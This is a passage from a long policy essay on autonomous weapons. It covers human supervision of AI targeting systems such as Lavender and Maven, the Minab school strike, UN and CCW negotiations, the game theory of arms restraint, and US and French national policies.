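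The crews were there to prevent such mistakes, but their organisation had taught them to rely on the system. It would be unfair to treat that reliance only as the crews' own weakness, and they are also the people most likely to be blamed.

In 1988 the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and fired. If this account is right, deferring to the machine would have saved everyone on the plane. Supervisors therefore need to know when their system is likely to be wrong. Teaching them to distrust it in general is much easier, but it would not prevent a mistake like this one.

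### Twenty seconds for a target

Lavender is a decision-support system that the Israeli army used in Gaza to pick out suspected fighters. According to *Black Box Warfare*, quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), Lavender identified more than 37,000 targets in the early weeks of the campaign, and reports suggested that many operators approved its proposals in as little as 20 seconds. The reader wondered how this could fit with a study that found soldiers wary of algorithms.

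Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such quick decisions were probably wrong. Citing a *Washington Post* investigation, they say the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. An outsider would need the army's own review records to determine whether the reports are right. The experiment can't determine this, because soldiers who know researchers are watching may take more care than soldiers with a queue of targets and a commander waiting.

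The number of targets did not make 20-second reviews unavoidable either. Reviewing 37,000 people for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,200 hours, which 20 officers working ten hours a day could finish in about a month, so an army that spent only 20 seconds on each person would have chosen to do so.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the most important human decision was how much doubt to accept. Suppose a commander chose a level at which one proposal in ten was wrong (the rate is invented). A list of 37,000 people would then include 3,700 by mistake, and an operator who saw little beyond the software's output could not remove many of them, however long she looked.

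### A thousand targets in a day

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. They used the Maven Smart System, a Palantir program that combines intelligence from many sources and helps staff find and rank targets.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is an average of one every 86 seconds, but people may have spent longer than that on each target, because many can review targets at the same time and they may have done some of the work before the war. At that rate, fifty teams working in parallel could have spent 72 minutes on each target.

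The total amount of human work is more informative. According to *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026), an American army corps used Maven to do with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. If 2,000 people work around the clock on 1,000 targets a day, each target gets 48 hours of work, compared with 29 minutes if there are only 20 people. These are not the staff numbers for the Iran campaign, but they show how a faster system can leave less human attention for each target even though a person still approves every one.

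On the first day, American missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh primary school in the town of Minab. More than 150 people died, over 120 of them children. Most of what the public knows about the causes comes from officials who described an unpublished Pentagon inquiry to Bloomberg. The site had once been part of a military compound. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, satellite pictures showed walls and separate entrances by 2017, and a football pitch and children's play markings in 2018. An American analyst recorded changes at the site in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Others reviewed the building in later years, but nobody corrected the database.

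Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reports that the officials also told Bloomberg some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence. They mentioned cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming assault that left less time for checks. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since built tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

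Others put the blame elsewhere. President Trump said in March that Iran had hit the school. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting, blamed a failure of fundamental targeting standards in comments to The Intercept (2026). Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, and a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime. The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators had examined whether AI was to blame, and that Anthropic's language model Claude worked with Maven to identify points of interest but did not directly create targets. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that the available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. In July the Associated Press (2026) found that the US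 government had neither accepted blame nor released its findings.

On this evidence, software did not create the error, and a slower process run entirely by people might have made the same error, since the false record had survived earlier reviews. Maven most likely contributed by giving people a reason not to check. Kahn and colleagues distinguish acting on a machine's wrong advice from failing to act because the machine gave no warning. Their experiment could test only the first, and Minab looks more like the second. Good results with wrong advice do not show that officers will notice a missing warning.

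Minab is also a hard case for the human-decision position. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, wrote that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot. If they did so here, the strike met even the strict requirement that a person approve each target. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons would not have added a safeguard, because it does not cover software that only recommends targets, as Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems*.

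### No time to answer, and no way to be heard

The Minab school was a fixed building, and an officer could have taken another day to look at it. The crew of a ship under missile attack doesn't have that much time. If radar picks up a missile 25 kilometres away, it arrives in about 83 seconds at 300 metres a second, just below the speed of sound, and in about 29 seconds at 850 metres a second.

The crew cannot spend all of that time deciding. If the radar needs ten seconds to establish what it is tracking, and the ship must fire at least 15 seconds before impact (both figures are invented), the captain has 58 seconds to think about the slower missile and four to think about the faster one. If four fast missiles come together, she has one second for each, which is too short to check whether it is really a missile, however well trained she is.

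Earlier warning would help more than quicker reactions. To give the captain 58 seconds against the faster missile, the ship would have to detect it about 71 kilometres away, perhaps with the help of an aircraft that can detect missiles beyond the ship's horizon. Without that warning, she makes her real decision when she switches the guns to automatic. She can still consider whether friendly aircraft or airliners are nearby, but only before the missiles appear.

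Jamming can stop a supervisor from controlling a weapon even when she has plenty of time to intervene. A drone's operator sends commands by radio and receives video in return. A jammer broadcasts noise on the same frequencies, so the receiver can't pick out the signal. A jammer closer to the drone than the operator is has an advantage, because the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is ten kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is one kilometre from it, the noise reaches the drone 100 times as strongly as the commands do. A jammer close to the operator can instead drown out the video, in which case she may still be able to order the drone to stop but not know that she should.

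Engineers can make jamming harder by switching frequencies rapidly, using directional antennas, or connecting the drone to its operator with a long optical fibre, but none of these guarantees a link. If the drone is set to continue its attack when it loses contact, the enemy can remove the supervisor's veto and make the drone fully autonomous by jamming the link. The army could have the drone break off instead, but then the enemy could protect himself with a jammer, so the army has a strong reason to let the drone carry on alone. Whoever launches the drone has to choose between these options in advance, and that choice may matter more than anything the supervisor does later.

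### Making supervision count

Supporters of human control can answer that bad supervision is a reason to improve it. The cadets' results suggest that people can learn to rely on AI more sensibly, and the Israeli study found that more information encouraged more thoughtful judgements. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs made people verify the software's output themselves, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust. For the Minab school, a useful screen would have shown the date of the last check and a recent satellite picture beside the label "military".

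An army can also test whether its supervisors notice mistakes. Airport security staff have to spot fake weapons that a computer inserts into their X-ray images. A targeting staff could have to spot known schools and clinics hidden among the proposed targets, in exercises or with a block that prevents attacks on them. The officers' approval of the other targets would be a meaningful check if they caught 18 out of 20 of these sites, but not if they caught two. Such a test would also cover missing warnings, which the West Point experiment left out.

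Another reply is to slow down targeting. Shereshevsky gives the example of an intelligence staff that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that produces 50 in a day. At more than 18,000 targets a year, each would get less than a hundredth of the attention unless the army hired more reviewers. He worries that even accurate systems would remove a restraint on war, since armies have often lacked the capacity to attack every lawful target. His proposals with Yuval Shany include limiting AI-assisted strikes that harm civilians to high-value targets, or presuming such strikes unlawful above a fixed level of harm.

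Slowing down to review a target again is risky only if the target can move or is about to attack. A rocket launcher, for example, may drive away during the second review and fire on a town the next morning. By contrast, the record on the Minab school had been wrong for years, and the Pentagon could have rechecked the fixed sites on its list before the war began. Shereshevsky himself leaves open whether armies without AI would destroy much less in a bitter urban war.

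Some would allow autonomy only for defence against objects, where decisions are fastest. This seems the best answer to the 29-second missile, but it needs a further condition, because a system built to shoot down missiles can also kill a pilot, as the Patriot deaths show. Commanders would have to keep friendly and civilian aircraft out of the area, or turn off the automatic mode while any are there.

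Douer and Meyer doubt that keeping people involved will make sense for long. They think future weapons will almost certainly be better than people at telling combatants from civilians, and that armies will have to choose between full autonomy and limits on autonomous systems. They fear that anything in between will put people at consoles only to satisfy regulations. But their model gives a person a substantial share when she has good information that the machine lacks. For example, a patrol leader who has just spoken to the family in a house knows something that a drone overhead cannot see, even if the drone is better at recognising rifles.

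Supervision changes the outcome when the supervisor has her own information, enough time to use it, a working link to the weapon and superiors who will accept a refusal. An officer with a day to check a building against new images can have all of these. Someone who sees only the software's conclusion, or has one second for each missile, has no real control. In such cases, the people who control the weapon are those who set the confidence level, chose the automatic mode or decided what the drone would do if it lost its link. Because the operator may have nothing left to decide when she is asked, the human-decision position should require these people to know what they are authorising.

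## Can any of the three positions become international law?

A treaty could require every army that launches an autonomous weapon to know what it is authorising, including armies that would prefer not to know. To make such a treaty, states must turn an ethical position into a rule that governments can obey, and then agree to it.

### A rule for each position

The position that autonomous weapons are wrong in themselves implies a ban. Most supporters would limit the ban to machines that choose people as targets, so that it would not cover the guns that protect ships from missiles. That limit leaves open whether the ban would cover machines that target tanks and aircraft with people inside. A weapon covered by the ban would be unlawful even if it made fewer mistakes than any soldier.

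The duty-to-use position implies performance standards without a ban. A state could field any weapon if agreed tests showed that it caused less wrongful harm than the crews it would replace. Taken literally, the position would also oblige the state to use the weapon. That seems an odd requirement for a treaty, but part of it may already be law. Article 57 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to take all feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, to spare civilians. An army that sent a careless crew when it had a machine better at telling civilians from combatants might have to justify its choice. The law still lacks a performance standard and someone other than the manufacturer to test weapons against it.

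Russia has used part of this argument. It told a meeting in September 2026 that autonomous weapons had big advantages in reducing harm and that it saw no convincing case for new limits, according to *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial UN transcript produced with speech-recognition software. But Russia proposed no test that a weapon would have to pass, and without one, states could use the argument to justify a bad weapon as easily as a good one.

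The human-decision position implies a requirement of human control, and whoever drafts it has to deal with the dispute over what makes control "meaningful".

### What the Red Cross would prohibit

The ICRC has proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and restricting all others. It summarises the proposal in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026).

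The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language that would bar states from developing or using a weapon set off by the "presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or one whose target profile represents people. The quoted phrase is almost the same as the wording the 1997 landmine treaty uses to define an anti-personnel mine. Other autonomous weapons could attack only "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. To explain this limit, the ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that an army borrows to move troops and then returns to civilian use. A machine that still had the bus on its target list would kill ordinary passengers, whereas a tank is unlikely to change roles like this.

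That restriction would not have saved the nineteen passengers whose bus an armed vehicle misidentified as a troop carrier, because it still allows attacks on troop carriers, which are military objectives by nature. It protects civilians when a target's status changes, but not when software misidentifies the target. To address misidentification, the ICRC relies on its ban on unpredictable weapons and on limits that keep other autonomous weapons away from civilians.

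The proposal would ban the use of autonomous weapons that people who consider them wrong in themselves most object to. The drone that lost its link would not be allowed to fire at the man by the wall, however accurate its software. But it could still find and attack tanks, so anyone who also objects to it killing their crews will want a wider rule.

Supporters of the human-decision position would get limits that people set before launch, which is enough under the looser definitions of human control. They would not get the strictest version, which requires a person to decide separately about each death.

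Those who believe there is a duty to use autonomous weapons seem to lose most, because the ban would apply even to a machine that spared more civilians than soldiers do. Yet they could accept most of the reasons for it in the ICRC's working paper, at least for now. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which a weapon aimed at people would not risk attacking civilians, the wounded or soldiers trying to surrender. It also expects that police forces might acquire such weapons and that armed groups might modify or misuse them. Better software would weaken the first reason but not the others, since a more accurate weapon is also more useful to a death squad. Supporters of the duty to use could therefore accept the treaty if it required a review of the evidence every ten years, say. Someone who thinks machine killing is wrong in itself would not want the ban to depend on such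 a review.

### What the experts agreed in September

A Group of Governmental Experts does the CCW's drafting. It met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026, led by Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. On 4 September 2026 it adopted a set of "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The elements describe the weapons, affirm that the law of war applies to them, require control and human judgement, list ways to reduce risk from design to use, and deal with responsibility.

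Earlier drafts went further. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the group's December working draft, prohibited the use of a weapon if nobody could anticipate and limit its effects in an attack as the law requires. Under the draft, states were not to make or transfer weapons that they could not use lawfully. It also called for states to confine autonomous weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, and to ensure that a weapon could not significantly change its own mission without human intervention.

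In the last week, In den Bosch removed the paragraph on making and transferring weapons. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another unofficial transcript, that some delegations would not accept the word "shall" because it sounded like a treaty. Replacing it with "should" might have weakened obligations that states already had, so he left the paragraph for possible future negotiations.

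Brazil complained that the final text had also lost its references to reliability, predictability and traceability, along with the ban on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate or limit. The ICRC had asked the group to keep that ban and add another on weapons aimed at people. Austria blamed a few delegations for last-minute changes.

The September text kept the requirement for human control, so it is closest to the human-decision position. But the delegations that praised this part, including Brazil and the United States, described control and judgement as ways to uphold the law. On that view, a person is needed only if the machine cannot act lawfully without one. Supporters of the human-decision position want a person to decide even when the machine could act lawfully alone. According to the United Nations transcript for 4 September, Turkey stated for the record that the wording created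 no new legal standard and did not require constant direct human control. Russia wanted each state to choose its own methods. Russia and Austria could both accept the requirement because it does not say how close to the attack a person must decide.

### From 163 votes to "elaborate"

Outside the CCW, international action has had wide support for several years. The UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions, and its second a year later by 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions. The second provided only for consultations because, according to Human Rights Watch, a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed negotiations. The UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) asked for the experts' elements "with a view to future negotiations". In October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution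 in the Assembly's disarmament committee that called for negotiating an instrument, according to an ICRC statement quoted by A News. About as many states therefore backed negotiations in 2026 as had backed consultations in 2024.

An "instrument" does not have to be a treaty, though, and fewer states have asked for binding rules, around 100 according to Khaama Press. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted 66 parties to the CCW that were ready to negotiate from the experts' text. That is just over half of the treaty's 128 members and would be enough to win a majority vote, but the CCW does not hold votes.

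The treaty's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed negotiations on a binding instrument. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) reports that the United States, Russia and Israel did most to block the negotiations, mainly because they opposed binding rules. According to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, the conference's president, Julien Thöni, told reporters that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

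Early on Saturday 21 November, the delegates settled on a different verb, agreeing to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The expert group will draft the instrument and recommend what legal force it should have, so it could still become a binding protocol to the CCW, as Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, stressed. The ICRC regretted the outcome as a missed opportunity.

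The new mandate requires the experts to write an instrument, whereas until September they were collecting elements that one might contain. But they will start with the same disagreement that led to the strongest paragraphs being cut from the September text. That month, Austria warned that another mandate merely to deliberate would resolve none of the outstanding issues, and the new mandate does not oblige the opponents of binding rules to give way.

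The opponents want different things. Turkey rejects a binding instrument outright. In September the United States asked for several more years of work, with more meetings, specialist subgroups and voluntary exchanges about how each state applies the law. India also wanted time to deliberate and warned against stigmatising new technology. China welcomed the experts' report and asked only for a mandate that everyone could accept.

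Singapore made a better argument for waiting. It accepted that many states regard a binding treaty as the gold standard, but said a treaty would hardly be effective if the states with the most capable weapons stayed out. This is a serious objection to a treaty among states that have no such weapons. But accepting it would give the most capable states a veto, since they could make any treaty premature by refusing to join.

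Blanchard, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, says in *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that governments privately consider many options between a treaty and nothing, such as political declarations or guidance on how existing law applies. Blanchard thinks a public debate about "ban or bust" hides some of their common ground. Switzerland, for example, wants a binding instrument but would accept one that combined binding and political commitments.

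### A definition that leaves room for argument

States struggled for more than a decade to define autonomous weapons. The September text contains what the experts call a characterization, which the United States counted among the group's main achievements. But *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems: Consensus Without Agreement?* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) reasonably asks whether there is consensus without agreement.

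Before the group adopted the characterization, In den Bosch read his understanding of it into the record. He understood it to cover any system capable of selecting and engaging targets by itself, whatever its makers designed it for. Much like the Pentagon, he excluded weapons that attack only a particular formation chosen by an officer, but included those that find members of a class of target on their own.

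The capability test also covers a drone that could choose its own targets but normally waits for an operator's approval. This helps inspectors, who would not need to know how an army had used the drone on a given day. But it also includes many drones that armies say they keep under close control, and governments will accept only mild rules for such a broad category.

Even so, no state has committed itself to this definition. It is a working characterization, Turkey called it descriptive, and the December draft expressly allowed for excluding certain types of system later. A government could therefore accept the wording in September and argue in 2028 that its missiles fall outside it. Delegations also disagreed about the rest of the text a few days after adopting it. France and Spain said it followed the two-tier approach of prohibitions and regulations, while Cuba regretted that it did not.

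### The price of consensus

Because the CCW decides by consensus, any one of its 128 states can block an agreement that all the others want. Procedure also takes up time. The meeting that set the 2026 calendar lasted 31 minutes and skipped its general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. At the November conference, procedural disagreements prevented states from reviewing how well they were carrying out the existing treaty.

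Campaigners have long wanted to move the subject to the General Assembly, where more countries could take part and, as Stop Killer Robots' *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023) points out, no military power has a veto. But a majority there can only open negotiations and adopt a text, and a treaty binds only the states that ratify it. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a vote of 167 to 5 for informal exchanges on military AI, which bind nobody. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi voted against even that.

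The one real advantage of consensus is that the states with the weapons attend. Russia, India and South Korea said in September that they wanted to keep the subject in the CCW. Russia presumably wants this partly because the CCW can't adopt anything without its consent.

### Why both sides deploy

Even two rival states that both sincerely want a ban may end up deploying the weapons. In each cell of the table below, the first number is how good the outcome is for state A and the second is how good it is for state B, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

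| | B holds back | B deploys |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A deploys | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back too, or 4 by deploying and gaining a military advantage. If B deploys, A gets 1 by holding back, because it is at B's mercy, and 2 by deploying. So whatever B does, A does better by deploying, and the same is true of B. Both deploy and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither state is wicked or misunderstands the situation. A promise alone does not help, because each state gains by breaking it.

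Verification can change the choice. Suppose that inspectors have a probability *q* of discovering a secret deployment early enough for the other state to deploy as well. A state that cheats then gets 2 if they catch it and 4 if they don't. Treating the numbers as quantities and not just as a ranking, its expected result is

2*q* + 4(1 − *q*) = 4 − 2*q*.

Keeping the agreement gives 3, so cheating is worse than complying once *q*, the chance of discovery, is above one half. A cheat can expect 2.4 if that chance is 80%, but 3.6 if it is 20%, which is a good reason to try.

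Even good inspections do not guarantee restraint, because a state that is sure its rival will deploy autonomous weapons should deploy them too. Each state must therefore also believe that the other wants the agreement to last, and that belief would be naive without inspections.

### Inspecting a difference in software

Arms inspectors can count missiles, measure their silos and watch a factory gate. But the difference between an aircraft that waits for permission to fire and one that doesn't may be only a setting or a few files. An army could show inspectors the version that waits and load the other one later the same day.

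Inspectors could not tell from reading the program whether the weapon would attack a person, because a neural network consists largely of numbers produced by training. They would have to test the weapon and make sure that the army would use the same software. States are also reluctant to let anyone look at their software. Turkey said in September that nothing in the experts' report should require it to share source code or training data. Governments have decent reasons for this secrecy, because an enemy who had the software could search it for ways to fool the weapon.

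Evidence from the battlefield is easier to get but arrives later. If a drone hits its target while jamming blocks every signal, it must have steered itself, although an operator may have chosen the target earlier. Secure records of each attack could show whether a person or the weapon chose the target, if the army kept them and let investigators read them. This is why the loss of traceability from the September text matters. The records would often come too late to stop a state from gaining an advantage, but the fear of exposure might deter some states.

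The other approach is to base the ban on a visible feature of the weapon. The AI researcher Stuart Russell, who spent more than a decade working on verification for the nuclear test-ban treaty, describes one such compromise in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. Supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons who met in Boston in 2019 considered setting a minimum weight and explosive payload, which an inspector could check with scales. This would rule out swarms of tiny drones that hunt people but let the major powers keep their autonomous submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles below 400 grams.

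A size limit satisfies none of the three positions. It would allow larger machines to decide whom to kill, an objection Russell himself raises, and it sets no requirements for error rates or human control. He also expects manufacturers to press for smaller weapons and a black market to develop. However, the limit addresses the danger he fears most, cheap weapons that someone could release by the million, and states could detect violations.

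Russell's larger argument is that small autonomous weapons would become weapons of mass destruction within reach of many governments and armed groups, and so would make the great powers less safe. Richard Nixon reached a similar conclusion about biological weapons, and in 1969 the United States gave them up on its own. If Russell is right, the table's payoff for deploying alone should be lower. If it were 2.5 instead of 4, each state would prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and would need far less inspection to keep its word.

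The numbers could also be wrong in the opposite direction, because the table assumes that both states prefer mutual restraint to mutual deployment. Russia told the September meeting that autonomous weapons bring benefits, and American delegations have argued in Geneva that they can reduce risks to civilians. A government that really believes this would rather see both sides deploy, and no inspection scheme would make it want a ban. Verification could persuade a government that wants a ban but does not trust its rivals, but the two kinds of government are hard to tell apart in public debate.

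Performance standards do not create the same temptation. An army already has reason to test its weapons, because it does not want them to attack its own troops, and it loses little if its rival tests less. States could probably agree on testing without inspections, and the experts' elements already include measures of this kind. Each side would most suspect the other of cheating on a ban on targeting people.

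### Blinding lasers and landmines

Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons often point to the protocol on blinding lasers, which states added to the CCW in 1995. The ICRC cites it in its advocacy paper as proof that states can prohibit a weapon before its use becomes widespread. The comparison is encouraging in some ways, because the protocol came from the same treaty, under the same consensus rule, and the great powers accepted it. Supporters of the laser ban relied heavily on the feeling that deliberately blinding people is a cruelty no military advantage excuses, and people who consider autonomous weapons wrong in themselves rely on a similar feeling.

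But the lasers were easier to give up. The protocol bans only lasers "specifically designed" to blind people permanently, so armies kept the ones that measure distances and guide bombs. Armies also had many other ways to disable an enemy soldier. In terms of the table, a country gained little by deploying blinding lasers alone, so the protocol could do without inspections. Autonomous weapons could keep working under jamming and replace scarce crews, so the temptation to deploy them is much greater. The experts also rejected a definition based on what a weapon's makers designed it for, the kind of definition that kept the laser ban narrow.

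Timing also weakens the comparison with blinding lasers. The ICRC itself says that autonomous weapons are already here and spreading fast. Activists told WAMC's reporters that drones able to strike independently had appeared in some conflicts but had not been widely deployed. States may therefore still be early enough to ban weapons that target people before they are widely used, as they did with lasers, but they are decades late for weapons that target radars.

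States could get round the consensus rule by negotiating a treaty outside the CCW, as they did with landmines. In 1996 the CCW's members could agree only on tighter restrictions on mines, so Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban elsewhere. They signed it in December 1997. When an earlier CCW review conference failed to start negotiations on autonomous weapons in 2021, UNA-UK, a British group that supports the United Nations, saw the same conditions that had led to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions: a frustrated majority, an active campaign and a forum in which a few states could block progress. All three conditions remain after November 2026.

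Mines are much easier to ban, however. Inspectors can count stockpiles and watch soldiers blow them up, and parties to the treaty have destroyed tens of millions of mines. Nobody can be sure that every copy of a targeting program has been deleted. Even the landmine treaty never included the United States, Russia, China or India. It made mines shameful enough that some states outside it used them less, but in 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they were leaving because they feared war with Russia, which had never accepted the ban. States that gave up autonomous weapons while Russia kept them would be in the same position.

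A separate treaty might still be worth having. It could bind its members' armies and arms industries, and make machine attacks on people look as disreputable as laying mines among farms. The ban on weapons that target people would suit this approach best, because it is narrow and has a text ready. The ICRC blog post *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) argued for that ban on 3 December, less than two weeks after the conference. But India warned in September against splitting the work among several forums, as did South Africa, which wants negotiations. If the expert group recommends a voluntary code in 2028, the roughly 100 governments that want binding rules will have to choose between a weak agreement with the great powers and a strong one without them.

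## Can one government or one company act on these positions alone?

The CCW's members have until 2028 to write an instrument, which might not be legally binding. Until then, most rules specific to autonomous weapons will be those that governments set for their own forces and the conditions that companies attach to the technology they sell.

### What the American directive requires

The best-known national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. The 2023 version still applied in September 2026, pending an update President Trump ordered in June. In a memorandum that month, he told national security agencies to adopt AI faster and keep it reliable and controllable, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026).

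The directive deals mainly with approval. Several senior officials, including under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, must approve an autonomous weapon before a service develops it and again before the service fields it. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected don't need this review, and neither do supervised defences that protect ships and bases from sudden missile attacks. The deputy secretary can waive the review if the military need is urgent.

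The directive also requires safeguards against hacking, realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and technology that the relevant staff can explain. Deveraux doubts that machine learning can always meet this last requirement and suggests the Pentagon may have to rely more on auditing a weapon's actions afterwards.

Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Deveraux counts nearly two dozen uses of "appropriate" in the short document, which never sets a level. An American working paper from 2018 gives an example of what could qualify. It argues that using an autonomous weapon confined to an enemy headquarters complex is much like shelling the complex with artillery. A person has judged that everything inside the boundary is a military objective, so nobody has to approve each target.

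Robert Work, the former deputy defence secretary, says in CNAS's *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021) that some readers wrongly think the directive requires a human in or on the loop. It sets up a process through which senior leaders can approve or reject new uses of autonomy, including full autonomy. Work also describes CAPTOR, a mine that the US Navy fielded in 1979, which left all human judgement to the planning stage. It was anchored in deep water and released a torpedo when it detected the sound of a hostile submarine, but did not attack surface ships. Work considers the risk of a mistaken attack extremely low, because there were no civilians under the sea and friendly submarines knew where the mines were.

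Officials describe current practice as stricter than the directive requires. According to NDTV, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The directive doesn't guarantee that this will continue. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April, calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but doesn't supply them.

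### A stricter policy in France

France has gone further in public. In 2019 Florence Parly, then the armed forces minister, said that France would not entrust life-and-death decisions to a machine that acted fully autonomously and beyond all human control. In 2021 the ministry's ethics committee advised France to give up fully autonomous lethal weapons.

However, the committee defined these weapons narrowly, as machines that could change their own rules of operation and go beyond the limits their commanders had set. It would accept a "partially autonomous" weapon that identifies and attacks targets within limits of time, area and circumstances that commanders have fixed. A munition that hunts radars over empty desert for half an hour might well qualify, even though no person would approve each individual attack.

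The French and Pentagon policies may differ less in practice than in their slogans. The clearest difference is that France rules out one category of weapon in advance, while the Pentagon lets senior officials consider any proposal. Either government could change its policy without asking another country.

### Rules for the officer who launches the weapon

Deveraux, a US Army major, complains that the Pentagon's directive explains how to develop an autonomous weapon but gives commanders little guidance on when to use one. In January 2026 he proposed rules covering certification, authority, restrictions and accountability.

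To be certified, operators would have to complete coursework and simulated missions. An existing organisation, such as the Army's artillery training centre, would be in charge of doctrine and training.

The rules on authority would set out which commanders may order a launch. For the most controversial weapons, which would operate deep in enemy territory, Deveraux suggests the commander of a division or a joint task force. A brigade or even a battalion commander could launch the others. He warns against reserving the decision for the defence secretary because that would make the weapons too hard to use. He would consider there to be enough human judgement if a trained staff had planned a lawful attack.

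Restrictions would limit what a weapon may attack, where it may go and how long it may operate without human contact. The department could impose some of these on everyone, and a unit's staff would set the rest with a checklist for each mission.

To ensure accountability, the army would investigate unintended attacks and share what it learned, perhaps through a database like the one the Pentagon uses for aviation safety. Deveraux does not think a commander or operator should lose their job after every such attack.

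### A minefield in the air

One of Deveraux's scenarios uses all four parts. An army wants to stop enemy vehicles from crossing a stretch of ground. Instead of burying mines, it sends loitering munitions to circle overhead and dive on vehicles that enter. The army can switch these munitions off to let neutral traffic through, or move them elsewhere within minutes, which it can't do with ordinary mines.

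Certified operators would help plan this minefield and, if communications allowed, monitor it from headquarters. A published order would authorise the commander to set it up. The munitions could attack only armoured or tracked vehicles inside the boundary, which should protect most civilian traffic. Afterwards the staff would account for every munition and check what it had hit.

The rules offer less protection when Deveraux moves the minefield to a supply road in enemy territory. He suggests that the munitions there might attack any group of three or more vehicles, or anything they classify as a bulk fuel carrier. Three buses taking people out of a town would meet the first condition. He assumes the enemy must use the road to move ammunition and fuel, but civilians may have to use it too.

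It also becomes harder to hold anyone accountable. Deveraux acknowledges that the munitions could attack without anyone on their own side knowing, and he proposes checking later with surveillance. But an investigation starts only when someone reports a possible mistake, and on this road the only witnesses may be on the enemy's side. The army could send a second drone to film each attack and bring the recording home. If it can't do that, it shouldn't claim it will hold anyone accountable for what happens there.

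### Ethics or procedure?

Deveraux takes his main test from seven principles that Work had already proposed for using such weapons in combat. The principles are meant to preserve human judgement and responsibility, and to make unintended attacks and loss of control less likely. In Work's view, people have exercised appropriate judgement if the weapon's use is part of a sequence "tied directly to a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack". Deveraux adds the administrative detail of who trains the operators, who signs the order and who investigates.

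Deveraux justifies autonomous weapons mainly by arguing that they are coming and that commanders need to be ready. Work also makes a humanitarian case. He cites an analysis in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan. He says human operators made most of those mistakes, and he expects AI to reduce them.

Neither test addresses whether a machine may choose whom to kill. To someone who thinks this is wrong in itself, certifying the operators makes the practice better organised but still wrong. A supporter of the duty to use autonomous weapons would want a rule requiring the commander to compare the machine with her available crews, but Deveraux has no such rule. Supporters of the human-decision position get more of what they want, since a named commander would sign an order with limits. But whether she has decided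 on a particular attack still depends on how tight the limits are.

This is a reason to add to Deveraux's rules rather than discard them. A written restriction can put an ethical judgement into effect as soon as someone makes it. If the Pentagon forbade autonomous attacks on people, it would adopt much of what the ICRC wants without waiting for a treaty. Deveraux mentions this option, but objects that allowing only easily recognised targets, such as air defences and tracked vehicles, would make the weapons less useful. He is probably right, and the Pentagon would have to decide how much usefulness to give up.

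### A supplier keeps two restrictions

Companies can also set limits by prohibiting certain uses of their products. In 2026, one such limit led to a dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War.

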